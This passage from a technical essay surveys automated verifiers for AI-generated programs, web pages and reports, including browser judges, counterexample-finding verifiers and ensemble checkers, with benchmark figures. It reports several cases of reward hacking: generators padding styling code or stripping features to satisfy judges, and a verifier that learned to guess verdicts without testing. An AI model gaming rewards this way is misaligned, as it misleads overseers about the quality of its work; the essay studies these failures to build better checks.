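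Chance may also explain some of the differences in best-of-N accuracy. With about 100 tasks, a figure near 65% has a margin of error of about nine points. Using the same tasks for every version makes comparisons somewhat more precise, but some runs produced no readable report, so the versions were not scored on identical sets of programs. In a second experiment, v4 with apparently the same model reached only 62.6%, almost exactly what v3 scored in the first. Tau was more stable, at 0.493 in the second experiment.

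The drop from 67.4% to 59.6% is weaker evidence against detailed rules than it seems, because tau hardly changed between v4 and v5 and the team compared the five versions on only one model. The right amount of detail may depend on how well a model follows instructions, so a stronger model might cope with v5.

The table's biggest omission is a row for the original, reading-only instructions. Without that row, the table doesn't show how much the evaluator gained from running tests, which is the main reason to use an agent for this work. The DevAI experiments don't show this either, because their agent judge wrote no tests.

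### Using test suites to validate their replacement

The Qwen team measured the evaluator by how often it agreed with fixed test suites, even though it had built the evaluator because it considered such suites inadequate for programs of this size. Suppose one bookkeeping program passes every original test but duplicates entries when they are imported again, while another handles imports correctly but fails a test of date formats. An evaluator that prefers the second program is counted as wrong. An evaluator that agreed perfectly with the suite would miss the same faults as the suite.

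However, the test suites in *NL2Repo-Bench* are fairer than most. Its annotators wrote each specification from a finished library, using a scanner to list every class and function and then describing everything the tests exercise. A senior engineer also examined the tests that coding agents failed in trial runs, and corrected faults in the specifications and test environments. An honest attempt should therefore rarely fail because it uses a different function name, as one did with `post_entry` in the bookkeeping example.

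Because of this care, a failed test usually points to a real defect, but a program can pass a suite and still have faults the tests do not cover. The suites are therefore more reliable for exposing false positives, which makes the 62.5% figure worrying. The 68 programs that received a passing score under v4 failed, on average, more than a third of the original tests. A single missing function can cause many tests to fail, so the programs may have fewer defects than the figure suggests, but the evaluator was probably too lenient.

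The same care makes the tasks less like those the team designed the evaluator for. *NL2Repo-Bench* specifies which interfaces the generator must provide and which directory structure it must use. A specification for the bookkeeping program would leave much of that open, and the evaluator would have to discover how each program works before testing it. The validation set provides little evidence of the evaluator's accuracy in that situation.

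The results may be optimistic for two other reasons. The team revised the instructions and chose the best version on the same 104 tasks, and it reports no separate set for confirming the choice. It also picked attempts whose test results differed widely, which makes them easier to rank than four similar attempts from a single strong model. Generators have since improved. The best agents passed about 40% of the tests when the benchmark appeared in December 2025, while *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) lists 75.3% for Claude Opus 5 and 56.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

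*SpecGuardBench* (2026) partly avoids this circularity. It has an agent write test scenarios and executable checks from a specification, a repository and a reference implementation. A good set of checks accepts implementations that satisfy the specification, rejects those that violate it, and exercises the relevant code thoroughly. A developer could test the Qwen evaluator in the same way by removing the duplicate check from a correct bookkeeping program and seeing whether the evaluator notices. The developer would then know the right verdict in advance without relying on an old test suite, although planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones.

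Another approach is to improve the reference tests. *ICAE-Bench* (2026) adds robustness tests to each project's original ones. It also has a model review the source code, because both narrowly hard-coded and maintainable solutions can pass functional tests. Having an agent write the extra tests is risky, since *TestSuiteBench* (2026) reports that coding agents struggle to write strong test suites from specifications.

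### A judge that operates web pages

A web page can load without errors and still look wrong or ignore a click. The Qwen team first judged pages with a model that read the source code, looked at screenshots and scored a checklist of about 26 items. Over 671 tasks, this static judge ranked eight generators in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.81 or 0.91 depending on the model used. When comparing two individual pages, it agreed with people only 34% to 41% of the time, though ties may partly explain this. Still, each training reward depends on the score of a single page, so the judge needs to be accurate on individual pages as well as on average.

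The static judge also cannot see what happens after a click, such as a menu opening or a form rejecting a bad entry. The team therefore built a browser judge, which works in four steps:

1. A program opens the page and collects information about its controls, its state and the keys it responds to. From the user's request, the system draws up a list of critical requirements and a list of details.
2. A planner model writes the complete list of actions, such as clicking, scrolling, filling in a form or pressing a key, before any of them takes place. (A later section covers the cost of choosing actions one by one.)
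3. Playwright, a program that controls web browsers, carries out the actions and records the screen, changes to the page and error messages.
4. A judge model looks at frames from the recording, together with the source code, and scores the page against the requirements.

The fixed plan can fail when a page does something unexpected. Suppose the bookkeeping program's web interface asks for confirmation after the first import. If the plan doesn't account for the dialog, the remaining clicks may do nothing and a working page will look broken. The plan may also miss some features. When the team also gave the planner the checklist, the average ratings of both models it tested rose by about 15 points on an Elo scale, the kind used in chess. A likely reason is that the earlier plans had left some working features untested.

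In reinforcement learning, the browser judge resisted one form of reward hacking. Generators trained with static judges wrote longer and longer styling code and JavaScript, which raised their scores more than it improved the pages. With the browser judge, code length stayed stable and the test scores ended higher. The team attributes this to basing the reward on the page's behaviour rather than its source code. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the judge model receives the source code along with the recording. Perhaps the recording makes it easier to see that the extra code does nothing.

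Other forms of reward hacking can survive a live browser. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning*, trained a generator mostly on small browser games. Their judge chooses each action after looking at the current screen, so it can respond to surprises. The generator learned to simplify the graphics and leave out features while keeping a few interactions that were easy to verify. Its functional scores rose as the games became uglier. To counter this, Wang and colleagues have a capable model build a reference page for each request before training starts. A second judge compares screenshots of the two pages and gives a penalty D, from 0 to 100, if the new page looks clearly worse:

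reward = (score from the browser judge − D) / 100

The penalty prevented the decline in visual quality, but it requires a good reference page for every training task.

The Qwen team also used its browser judge to select training data. An unfinished version of Qwen3.7-Plus produced four pages for each request, and the team fine-tuned the model on pages that the judge selected. The model's score on an internal benchmark with human graders rose from 78 to 84. The team did not report a control model fine-tuned on randomly chosen pages, so some of the six points may come from the additional training rather than the judge's selection. In the team's experiment with whole repositories, which a later section covers, training on randomly chosen data produced most of the gain.

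On a second internal benchmark, QwenWebBench, the model's Elo rating rose from 1509 to 1545. This is weaker evidence, because the browser judge appears to score this benchmark too, and a model trained on outputs the judge rated highly should do well with the same judge. When the team repeated the evaluation of a single model, its rating varied by up to 30 points, nearly as much as the reported 36-point gain.

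### Vision2Web: people choose the tests

*Vision2Web* (He, Hong and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 193 website tasks in which people decide in advance what to test. Experts drafted sequences of steps for each site's functions, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code turned the drafts into detailed instructions, and human reviewers removed redundant or ambiguous checks. Each functional test has an objective, a set of guided actions and criteria for passing.

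An agent then carries out these tests in the browser, one after another. It can find a login button wherever the generator put it, but it may not test anything outside its instructions. He and colleagues argue that a loose instruction such as "test the login function" makes agents behave unpredictably and produces results that others cannot reproduce. They also split long test sequences into separate ones, so that a failure in the product search does not stop the agent from testing the checkout. A separate model compares each page's appearance with the original design.

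Vision2Web avoids the circularity of the repository experiment because human annotators checked the agent's verdicts directly. They examined 250 test steps and agreed with the agent on 218, or 87.2%. The figure doesn't separate false positives from false negatives. A full website in the benchmark has about 28 test cases, so at that rate three or four verdicts per site would be wrong. The visual judge did less well. Its average rank correlation with human preferences was 0.66, compared with 0.78 between the human annotators.

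Some of the researchers had worked at Zhipu AI, whose GLM-4.6V model runs the functional tests. They disclose this, and they repeated the tests for three generators with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The overall functional score was 31.7 with GPT-5-mini and 31.4 with GLM-4.6V, and the ranking of the generators did not change. The two models could still have disagreed about individual tests.

Writing tests by hand is worthwhile for a benchmark that many developers will reuse. *WebCoder* (2026), for example, evaluates its generator on the 66 Vision2Web tasks that require an interactive site without a server, with two hours of development per task. Writing such tests for every request in a large training run would be much harder, whereas the Qwen judge can generate requirements for any new request. But the Qwen team does not report how often people agree with the judge's individual verdicts.

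On a web version of the bookkeeping program, the two designs would probably miss different things. Vision2Web's agent could close an unexpected dialog and carry on, but it would test a repeated import only if an expert had put one in the workflow. The Qwen planner could add that test by itself from the specification, but the same dialog might block the second import.

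## Searching for inputs that break a program, and training a verifier to find them

A verifier can take the requirements to test from a checklist, but it still has to find inputs that expose faults. In the bookkeeping program, one fault appears only when an import is repeated, and the other only when converted amounts do not round evenly. Several research groups have trained models to search for such inputs, mainly on contest problems, where a short program reads one input, prints one output and must be right on every allowed input.

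### What a counterexample proves

A counterexample is a legal input on which a program demonstrably gives the wrong result or fails. Proving a fault this way requires running the program and checking that the input is legal and the result is wrong. Contest organisers check the input with a validator, a small program that compares it with the limits in the problem statement. They check the result against the answer from a reference solution, a program trusted to be correct.

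A single failing input proves a program wrong, even if it has passed every earlier test. In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) describe two programs that earned full marks on the official tests of the USA Computing Olympiad (USACO) but failed on inputs from ARBITER, a verifier they had trained. The first program had to construct an array that respects given minimums and maximums, or print −1 if no such array exists. It used zero to mean "no minimum here", although zero is also a legal minimum. When ARBITER gave it an input that required a one-element array with a minimum of zero, the program printed −1, even though the array [0] meets the condition.

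The second program shows why an unsuccessful search proves little. ARBITER ran the program on 2,000 random inputs, compared the results with those of a slow but simple solver, and found no wrong answers. It then noticed a leftover loop whose running time grows with the square of the largest group of identical entries. It put all 200,000 entries into one group, so the program needed 40 billion steps and exceeded its time limit.

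An input on which two programs disagree proves less than a counterexample does. If the problem has a single right answer, at least one program is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which, and both may be. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the task is to keep removing neighbouring pairs from a list, scoring the difference between the two numbers each time, and to find the highest possible total. For the list 98, 77, 2, 86, 25, 79, 96, one program printed 159 and another printed 167, though both had passed the benchmark's tests.

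The disagreement picked out this input for checking, but a separate argument is needed to show which program is right. Removing 98 and 77, then 86 and 25, then 2 and 79 scores 21 + 61 + 77 = 159, so 159 is possible. Whether 167 is also possible depends on which number is left at the end. Numbers on opposite sides of it can never be paired, so each side must contain an even number of numbers, which leaves only 98, 2, 25 and the final 96 as candidates. The score from each side is at most the sum of the larger half of its numbers minus the sum of the smaller half. Adding the two sides gives limits of 157, 99, 122 and 159 for the four candidates, so 167 is impossible and the second program is wrong.

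### Agentic Verifier: inputs that separate two programs

Ma and colleagues, at Renmin University of China and the Qwen team, built Agentic Verifier for best-of-N selection among programs written for the same problem. Writing a complete test, including the expected output, is often as hard as solving the problem. Running two programs on the same input and comparing the results is easy, so the only difficulty is choosing the input. Random inputs rarely hit the unusual cases that matter. On USACO problems, selecting with 16 inputs from the official tests gave better programs than selecting with 64 random ones.

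The verifier receives the problem and two candidate programs. It can run both on trial inputs, study the results and revise its guess about where they differ. It ends by writing an input generator, a short program that prints one input, which is more practical than typing out a list of 200,000 numbers. The reward depends only on that input:

- −1 if the input is illegal or the generator is empty
- 0 if both programs give the same output
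- 1 if the outputs differ

The penalty matters because illegal inputs are an easy way to make programs produce different outputs. A program that expects at least one number may do anything when it gets none.

Ma and colleagues trained the verifier in two stages. In the first, called rejection fine-tuning, a 235-billion-parameter model attempted the task many times, and they fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter model on about 60,000 of the larger model's successful attempts. They then trained the smaller model with GRPO for 400 steps on 10,000 queries, favouring pairs of programs that only a few inputs can separate. On held-out test queries, the share of illegal inputs fell and the share of separating inputs rose. Every training pair had at least one known separating input, so the verifier never practised recognising two programs that behave alike.

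To choose among 64 programs, the verifier examines random pairs until it has produced 512 inputs. Every program then runs on every input. On each input, the programs that gave the most common output each receive one vote, and the program with the most votes wins. The vote substitutes for knowing which program is wrong. It works if the wrong programs make different mistakes, but if most of them share a mistake, an input that exposes it counts against the correct programs.

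The table gives the percentage of problems for which the program selected from 64 candidates was correct. "Best rival" is the highest score among six other selection methods, including random inputs, tests written by a model, and a model that scores the code without running it.

| Benchmark | Problems | 30B generator: random pick | Best rival | Agentic Verifier | 235B generator: random pick | Best rival | Agentic Verifier |
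|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USACO | 307 | 62.8 | 70.2 | 74.5 | 75.4 | 82.2 | 84.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 175 | 66.2 | 71.4 | 73.7 | 74.7 | 80.3 | 82.9 |
| OJBench | 232 | 28.9 | 34.1 | 34.9 | 37.1 | 44.2 | 48.6 |
| ICPC-Eval | 118 | 16.6 | 22.2 | 25.8 | 23.6 | 29.7 | 31.2 |
| CodeForces | 64 | 33.2 | 42.3 | 46.4 | 39.7 | 46.9 | 50.9 |

The gains of up to 10 to 15 percentage points in the paper's abstract are relative to picking a program at random. The gains over the best rival method in this table range from 0.8 to 4.4 points, and a four-point gain on CodeForces is two or three problems. Still, Agentic Verifier came first in all ten comparisons, which would rarely happen by chance.

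Ma and colleagues also report that Agentic Verifier's advantage grows on hard problems. On the hardest part of OJBench, with the larger generator, they report scores of 44.0% for Agentic Verifier and 24.7% for random inputs. But no weighting of the easy, medium and hard scores gives the overall scores in the table, so the breakdown may cover only some of the problems.

The evidence that training helped is clearer. With 64 inputs per problem, selection using the untrained 30B model as verifier solved 78.8% of LiveCodeBench problems, compared with 79.5% for an untrained 235B model and 82.4% for the trained 30B model. On OJBench, the scores were 43.3%, 43.2% and 47.3%, in the same order. Training the 30B model added about four points on each benchmark, while using an untrained model almost eight times larger changed the scores by less than one point.

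### ARBITER: judging one program alone

A developer who has only one program cannot compare it with others. Deng and colleagues, at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Amazon, trained ARBITER for this case. It receives a problem statement and one program of unknown quality. It can run Python and shell commands in a sandbox, but it never sees the official tests, a reference solution, the validator or the result of checking its final answer. It submits three things:

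- a verdict, which is either "accepted" or a type of failure, such as a wrong answer or an exceeded time limit
- a diagnosis in plain language
- an input generator, unless it accepts the program or believes that it doesn't compile

After the submission, a judging system runs the program on the official tests to find the correct verdict. It then runs the generator, validates the input, and compares the program's behaviour with that of a reference solution. For a faulty program, the reward builds up in steps:

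| Step | Reward | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| The verdict says the program is faulty | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| The generator runs | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| The input is legal | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| The input breaks the program | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| The verdict names the right type of failure | 0.05 | 1.00 |

Suppose ARBITER makes four rollouts on one faulty program. The first accepts the program and gets a reward of 0. The second calls it faulty but submits a generator that crashes, and gets 0.05. The third submits a legal input that the program handles correctly, and gets 0.20. The fourth submits an input that breaks the program, and gets 1.00. Deng and colleagues use a form of GRPO that subtracts the group's mean reward, here 0.31, without dividing by the standard deviation. The advantages are therefore −0.31, −0.26, −0.11 and +0.69, so training makes only the fourth rollout more likely.

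If the reward depended on the verdict alone, the same rollouts would earn 0, 1, 1 and 1. The last three would each have an advantage of +0.25, so a blind guess would be reinforced as strongly as a proven fault. Deng and colleagues trained a model this way in a separate run. The training reward rose, but accuracy on validation programs stayed between 56% and 58%. The average number of tool calls fell from 4.9 per rollout to below one, and the share of rollouts that used no tools rose from 45% to over 70%. Since 85% of the 20,000 training programs were faulty, a model that always answered "faulty" would have been right 85% of the time. Under the full reward, the same strategy earns at most about 0.2 on average.

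Sound programs are harder to reward well, because no input can prove that a program is correct. ARBITER earns the full 1.00 for accepting a sound program even if it tested nothing. Always accepting would earn only 0.15 on average in this training set, but a set with more sound programs would make it more attractive. Deng and colleagues also tried subtracting 0.5 whenever ARBITER accepted a faulty program. On hard problems, the share of its acceptances that were right rose from 77.8% to 81.0%, but the share of sound programs it accepted fell from 76.7% to 62.9%. They left this penalty out of the final version. (Another penalty, for long responses, belongs to the later discussion of cost.)

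### How well ARBITER finds faults

Deng and colleagues measured counterexample success, the share of faulty programs that a verifier breaks, on two sets of programs. UOJ-Bench has 1,525 faulty submissions to an online judge, of which 1,046 had passed the standard tests before another user found an input that broke them. USACO-Judge has 900 programs, written by five language models and five people for 39 problems from the 2026 contests. A third of these programs are correct, so verdict accuracy, the share of programs correctly accepted or rejected, is meaningful only on this set. For models other than ARBITER and its untrained version with tools, the combined USACO-Judge figures are weighted averages of the published scores for easy and hard problems.

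| Verifier | Tools | Counterexample success, both sets | Verdict accuracy, USACO-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | No | 81.5% | 91.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | No | 75.7% | 86.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | No | 66.3% | 84.7% |
| ARBITER | Yes | 62.7% | 87.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Preview | Yes | 57.8% | 83.2% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, untrained | Yes | 40.6% | 71.4% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, untrained | No | 16.1% | 65.1% |

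The last two rows show the model that ARBITER started from. With tools but no training, it broke 40.61% of the faulty programs, and training raised that to 62.67%. Its verdict accuracy rose from 71.41% to 87.41%. The starting accuracy was only about four points above the roughly 67% that a verifier would score by calling every USACO-Judge program faulty. The trained model attempted a counterexample more often, and more of its attempts succeeded.

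Three larger models, without running any code, still found more counterexamples than ARBITER, so tools and training do not fully replace a more capable model. The gap is widest on the 1,046 well-hidden faults, of which GPT-5.5 exposed 77% and ARBITER 51%. Deng and colleagues did not run the larger models with tools. Tools raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Preview from 31.3% to 57.8%, so these models might also do better with them. ARBITER, however, costs far less to run than the larger models.

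ARBITER also rejects many sound programs. On the hard USACO problems, it accepted only 67% of them, and 17% of the programs it accepted were faulty. When it rejects a sound program, its "counterexample" cannot break the program, but only the judging system, which has a reference solution, can detect this. A user without one sees only the input and a confident explanation.

Three competitive programmers checked 400 of ARBITER's diagnoses and found 332 correct, 65 wrong and 3 too vague to be useful. In 37 of the wrong ones, ARBITER claimed without a valid counterexample that a program with full marks had a bug. Among programs that compile, correct diagnoses came with a working counterexample 71.6% of the time, compared with 10.3% for wrong or vague ones. Rewarding counterexamples therefore seems to favour correct diagnoses too, although the reward doesn't depend on whether the diagnosis is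 correct. The programmers agreed on all 400 labels before any discussion, which is unusual, but they could see the official results, which would have settled many cases.

A diagnosis also helped with repairs more than the input that proves the fault. In one experiment, GPT-OSS-120B revised its own programs for 12 hard problems, which initially scored an average of 12.8 out of 100. Revising without feedback raised the score to 21.8. Adding ARBITER's verdict and input generator raised it to 26.3, while adding the verdict and diagnosis raised it to 32.8. The diagnosis beat the generator in ten of twelve such comparisons. One likely reason is that the model received the generator's source code without the expected output, so it had to work out what went wrong.

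For a larger trial, Deng and colleagues used the six problems of the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI). Contestants may submit at most 50 programs per problem. GPT-OSS-120B wrote 50 programs for each problem or part of a problem, ARBITER reviewed them, and the model revised those that ARBITER rejected, up to five times. The reviews did not count towards the submission limit. The expected total score rose from 240.49 points before any revision to 385.46 after the fourth round, above the gold-medal threshold of 361.12.

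When the model relied on the official judge's feedback instead, its expected total was 334.6. Getting that feedback uses up submissions, so the model could start only ten programs per problem and submit each up to five times. The two methods also used different amounts of computation. The result shows that a verifier can help a model make better use of limited submissions, but not that the verifier's feedback is better than the judge's.

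ARBITER can also choose among finished programs, as Agentic Verifier does. Given 64 candidates per problem from the same 30B generator, ARBITER picked a correct program for 82.6% of LiveCodeBench problems with one review per program, compared with the 73.7% that Ma and colleagues report for Agentic Verifier. Eight reviews per program raised this to 84.6%, close to the 86.3% that perfect selection would reach. ARBITER judges each program separately, so it can favour a correct program even when its outputs differ from those of most other candidates. But ARBITER also runs on a newer model, Deng and colleagues generated a new set of candidates, and the two methods used different amounts of computation, so the whole difference cannot be attributed to the design.

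### RLAC: a critic that names one likely flaw

Agentic Verifier and ARBITER learn from programs collected beforehand. *RLAC*, short for reinforcement learning with adversarial critic (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), instead trains the generator together with a critic that looks for faults in its output. The critic names one probable flaw in an output, and an outside validator checks whether it is real. If it is, the critic earns 1 and the generator 0; otherwise the rewards are reversed.

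The method rests on a simple equality. Let R(c) be 1 if an output meets requirement c, and 0 if it does not. An output is fully correct only if every R(c) is 1, and then their product is 1. For zeros and ones, the product equals the smallest value:

∏ R(c) = min R(c)

A trainer who knew which requirement was most likely to fail could therefore check only that one, and the critic learns to pick it. In effect, the generator is trained to maximise the average of R(c), while the critic is trained to choose c to minimise it. This is equivalent to checking every requirement only if the critic always finds a violated one when it exists. If the critic misses it, faulty work earns the full reward.

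For programs, the generator writes eight solutions to each problem, and the critic proposes two test inputs for each solution. The validator runs a reference solution on each input to get the expected output, then checks whether the generator's program produces the same output. Training uses pairs of the generator's solutions to make those that passed more likely and those that failed less likely. The critic is trained the same way on its proposed inputs.

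Wu and colleagues describe a case in which the generator had to write code to resize a drawing canvas, "filling the new area with empty pixels". Its code always returned a blank canvas. Before training, the critic suggested testing the code on an empty canvas, which it handles correctly. After training, the critic suggested enlarging a filled canvas from 2×2 to 3×3, which reveals that the code erases the existing drawing.

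RLAC improved coding performance only slightly, raising Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct's average score on a set of benchmarks from 55.1 to 56.6. Training with a fixed set of tests reached 55.9, although it used about 22,000 problems and RLAC used only 2,000. Wu and colleagues report no repeated runs for code, so the 0.7-point difference between the two methods may be noise. RLAC also ran 192,000 tests instead of 7.86 million, but Wu and colleagues acknowledge that unit tests take little compute to run.

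That saving matters more when each check takes more resources. In a second experiment, the generator wrote eight-sentence biographies, and the validator looked up the fact the critic had questioned in Wikipedia. The share of correct facts reached 0.889 with 77,000 checks, compared with 0.867 with 439,000 checks for a method that checks every fact.

Other runs show which parts of the method are necessary. When the validator's answers were random, the share of correct facts fell slightly below that of the untrained model, from 0.619 to 0.607. The critic also has to keep learning. With a frozen critic, the share of its proposed tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% as the generator learned to avoid its habits, while a critic in training stayed above 39%. In the biography experiment, the frozen critic seemed to do slightly better, with 0.825 against 0.817. But the generator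 had achieved this by writing less: its biographies contained 17.8 correct facts on average, compared with 19.6 before training and 21.6 with the adaptive critic. (How the incentives change when two models train together is the subject of a later section.)

### From contest programs to work that takes hours

The evidence comes from short programs and short texts. *CodeHacker* (2026), which describes another system for attacking contest solutions, calls its framework "conceptually transferable" to SWE-bench and whole repositories, but this prediction is untested. Some parts of these methods should carry over to the bookkeeping program, but others depend on things that only contests provide.

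The standard of evidence carries over most easily. Instead of an input generator, the verifier can submit a script that anyone can rerun, such as one that installs the program, imports a statement twice and prints both totals. The lesson from the verdict-only run should also apply, probably more strongly. ARBITER could test a program in seconds, but it stopped testing once guessing was rewarded as well. A verifier that needs an hour to set up and close a year of accounts would have more to gain from guessing, if shorter rollouts bring any advantage.

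The reference solution is the main thing that doesn't carry over, because nobody has a second, correct bookkeeping program to compare with. The verifier can still recognise a crash or an endless loop without knowing the right answer. It can also check the program's results against each other using rules stated in the specification. For example, a second import must leave the total unchanged, and debits must equal credits after the year-end closing. Both faults in the bookkeeping program break rules of this kind. But if the program applied last month's exchange rate to every invoice, the books would still balance, and the verifier would have to calculate the right amounts itself.

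It is also less clear which inputs are legal. A contest problem gives exact limits for every input, while a specification for business software usually leaves gaps. Suppose a bank statement lists two payments of 40 euros to the same shop on the same day, and the program drops one as a duplicate. If a customer really can make two such payments, the statement is a counterexample. If the bank sometimes repeats a line by mistake, dropping one may be right. The canvas example has a milder form of this problem, which the reference solution settled.

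Comparing pairs of programs, as Agentic Verifier does, is harder for the same reasons. Two generators will choose different commands and file formats, so the same bank statement may not load in both programs without an adapter. Their balance sheets may then differ because the programs use different exchange rates, a choice the specification leaves open. The vote also needs many candidates, and 64 bookkeeping programs at eight hours each would take 512 hours of generator time.

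Training a verifier on large programs would require a source of reliable answers. Even for USACO-Judge, Deng and colleagues had to employ experienced programmers to write a validator for each of the 39 problems. Existing libraries could be one source. With the tasks in *NL2Repo-Bench*, a trainer could run the original library and the generator's copy on the same input and reward the verifier for finding legal inputs on which the copy is wrong. None of the three groups tried this.

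Finally, a contest program is wrong if a single legal input breaks it. By that rule, almost any sixty-file program is wrong, because a persistent verifier will eventually find an obscure input that the program mishandles. RLAC's objective has the same problem, since the worst requirement would nearly always fail. If every rollout in a group then scored zero, the generator would learn nothing from that group. The reward for large programs therefore has to reflect how serious the demonstrated faults are. A counterexample can prove that importing a statement twice doubles the payments, but someone still has to decide how much that fault should count compared with a misaligned column on the balance sheet.

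## Checking reports, spreadsheets and other work that has no test suite

A financial report contains dozens of claims that can be right or wrong independently, and a verifier can check most of them only by opening the files they came from. The report has no equivalent to running a contest program, which can prove that the program is wrong.

In *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (Luo, Gong and colleagues, 2026), four AI agents wrote 1,440 memos on 30 companies, each based on a fixed bundle of official filings. An automated checker split the memos into 77,272 claims and compared each claim with the same bundle. The filings contradicted only 1.2% to 1.8% of each agent's claims, but 37% to 41% of each agent's memos contained at least one contradicted claim. People reviewed 200 of the flagged contradictions and confirmed 188.

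If a memo makes n claims, and each is wrong independently with probability p, the chance of at least one error is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For the memos from a Qwen model, with p = 1.19% and about 53 claims each, the formula gives 47%, and the true figure was 41%. For OpenAI's Codex, with p = 1.77% and about 63 claims each, it gives 68%, but the true figure was 37%. Codex's errors were clustered, averaging three in each memo that had any, so a verifier that finds one error in a Codex memo has good reason to keep looking.

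These errors are hard to see without the source. One Codex memo on the retailer Home Depot listed comparable sales growth as "not disclosed", although the earnings release reported an increase of 0.8%. In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) gave three small language models factual claims, some with a changed number or name. Without a source, all three models sometimes accepted the same altered claim. With a trusted passage, all three never accepted the same one. That is a best case. When a search program supplied the passages instead, the models accepted fewer of the true claims. Larger models would also know more of the facts without a source.

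The source of a claim may also be code. *Beyond the Text* (2026) describes a system for checking research papers written by agents. The system records each claim with its dataset, settings and reported result, matches the claim to the part of the repository that should have produced the result, and then has an agent run the repository.

In a spreadsheet, claims also depend on one another. The financial-modelling tasks in *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026), a benchmark of business workbooks, have 15 sheets and require changes to 1,165 cells on average. Claude Opus 4.6 got about 90% of those cells right, but only 34% of its workbooks were entirely correct. The benchmark grades most tasks by comparing every cell with an expert's finished workbook. This works because the experts designed each task to have exactly one solution, but few real requests have only one.

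### When experts have written a checklist

Many benchmarks for office work instead use a rubric, a checklist that experts write for one task. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested verifiers on 24 investment-banking tasks with 67 to 128 requirements each. Two bankers independently judged every requirement and agreed on 92.1%. A senior reviewer settled the disagreements and corrected other mistakes.

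Dücker and colleagues sorted the requirements into nine kinds of check and compared four verifiers, including their own, Gandalf. Gandalf is an agent that opens a copy of the files and runs code on them. These are its error rates for five of the nine kinds:

| Kind of check | Gandalf's error rate | Range across the four verifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Match a figure to the brief or source data | 4.8% | 4.8–11.8% |
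| Recompute a figure from its inputs | 7.0% | 7.0–19.3% |
| Apply accounting conventions, such as signs | 10.9% | 10.9–23.9% |
| Trace a value across sheets or files | 15.4% | 14.1–28.8% |
| Judge fonts, colours and layout | 16.1% | 16.1–25.0% |

All four verifiers struggled to trace values between files, so access to the files does not solve that problem by itself. A simpler verifier, Archipelago, works from extracted text instead of opening the files. When both ran on Gemini 3 Flash, its overall error rate was 10.3%, compared with 9.2% for Gandalf. On a second set of tasks, from a simulated personal assistant, Archipelago's error rate was 21.8% and Gandalf's was 5.3%. Those tasks often required checking whether the assistant had really sent a message or created an event, and a text copy of the results is poor evidence of that.

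Gandalf and Sauron, the verifier from Sanayei and colleagues, both depend on a rubric. A new request has no rubric, so the verifier has to decide what to check.

### VeriHarness: ten attempts show where to look

*VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that has neither a rubric nor a reference answer. It uses the same model as the generator, so it is no stronger. It compares ten rollouts of the same task and uses the differences to choose what to check.

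The program first places all ten artifacts, their final folders and their traces beside the task and its source files. The verifier can read everything and run code, but it can write only to its own output folder and has no network access.

The verifier then compares the artifacts claim by claim. A claim can be a figure, a reading of the instructions, or the presence of something the task requires. For each claim, let π(v) be the share of rollouts that give the answer v. The entropy H measures how much the answers vary:

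H = − Σ π(v) log π(v)

The sum runs over the different answers. Zhang and colleagues call a claim a consensus claim if all the rollouts agree, which makes H 0, and a disputed claim if H is above 0. Different wordings of the same answer count as one answer. Leaving the claim out also counts as an answer, so a required section missing from one of ten reports is a disputed claim. The formula defines the two groups and is used to analyse results afterwards, but during a run the model finds the disagreements by reading.

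In the paper's worked example, a task asks for a company's revenue in the 2025 financial year, taken from the final financial report. Three rollouts answer:

| Rollout | Source used | Revenue | Currency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Draft report | 100m | USD |
| 2 | Draft report | 100m | USD |
| 3 | Final report | 120m | USD |

For the amount, the shares are 2/3 and 1/3, so H is about 0.64 with natural logarithms. For the currency, H is 0, but all three have it wrong, since the company reports in euros.

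Two investigators now work at the same time in separate contexts, meaning separate conversations with the model. Neither can read the other's notes.

The first, the disagreement resolver, takes the disputed claims and looks for the check that would best separate the competing answers. Here it looks at the version history, finds that the final report replaced the draft, and rules out 100m. Adding up the draft's revenue table again would help little, because the draft may be internally consistent. If the evidence contradicts every answer, the resolver can record a new one, but only if the evidence establishes the right answer. Otherwise the claim stays open.

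The second investigator, the consensus challenger, checks the claims that all the rollouts agree on. With no rival answer to compare, it must first think of how the shared answer could be wrong. It recomputes shared figures from the raw data, checks shared interpretations against the files named in the task, and searches the task description for requirements that every rollout missed. In the example, it compares the currency label with the source file's metadata and finds that the label should be EUR.

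A third context receives the task, the rollouts and both sets of findings, but not the investigators' conversations. It may uphold a finding, overturn it or leave it unresolved. It picks the rollout with the fewest proven defects as its base, giving more weight to important defects, and plans the revisions. In the example, rollout 3 is the obvious base, and the revision changes USD to EUR.

A majority vote would have returned 100m in dollars, with both the amount and the currency wrong. All three rollouts used the wrong currency, so even a perfect choice among them could not have corrected that error without revision.

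If no rollout is usable, the third context can build a new artifact from the sources. The evidence may also leave some questions unsettled. Suppose ten reports on the bookkeeping firm's accounts are split between two exchange rates for a late-paid invoice, and the instructions don't specify which to use. VeriHarness would present both readings if the format allowed it. A spreadsheet cell has room for only one, so VeriHarness would enter its preferred reading and mark the question as unsettled in its record.

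The method needs rollouts that did not influence one another. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), a panel of model judges debated its verdicts. Before the debate, the majority was wrong on 24 items, and 16 of those votes were split, which would have flagged them for checking. After three rounds, the majority was wrong on 22 items, and all of those votes were unanimous. Generators that read one another's drafts could well converge in the same way, leaving the resolver few disagreements to work from.

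### Five benchmarks, two models

Zhang and colleagues tested VeriHarness with Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8, each checking its own work, on five benchmarks:

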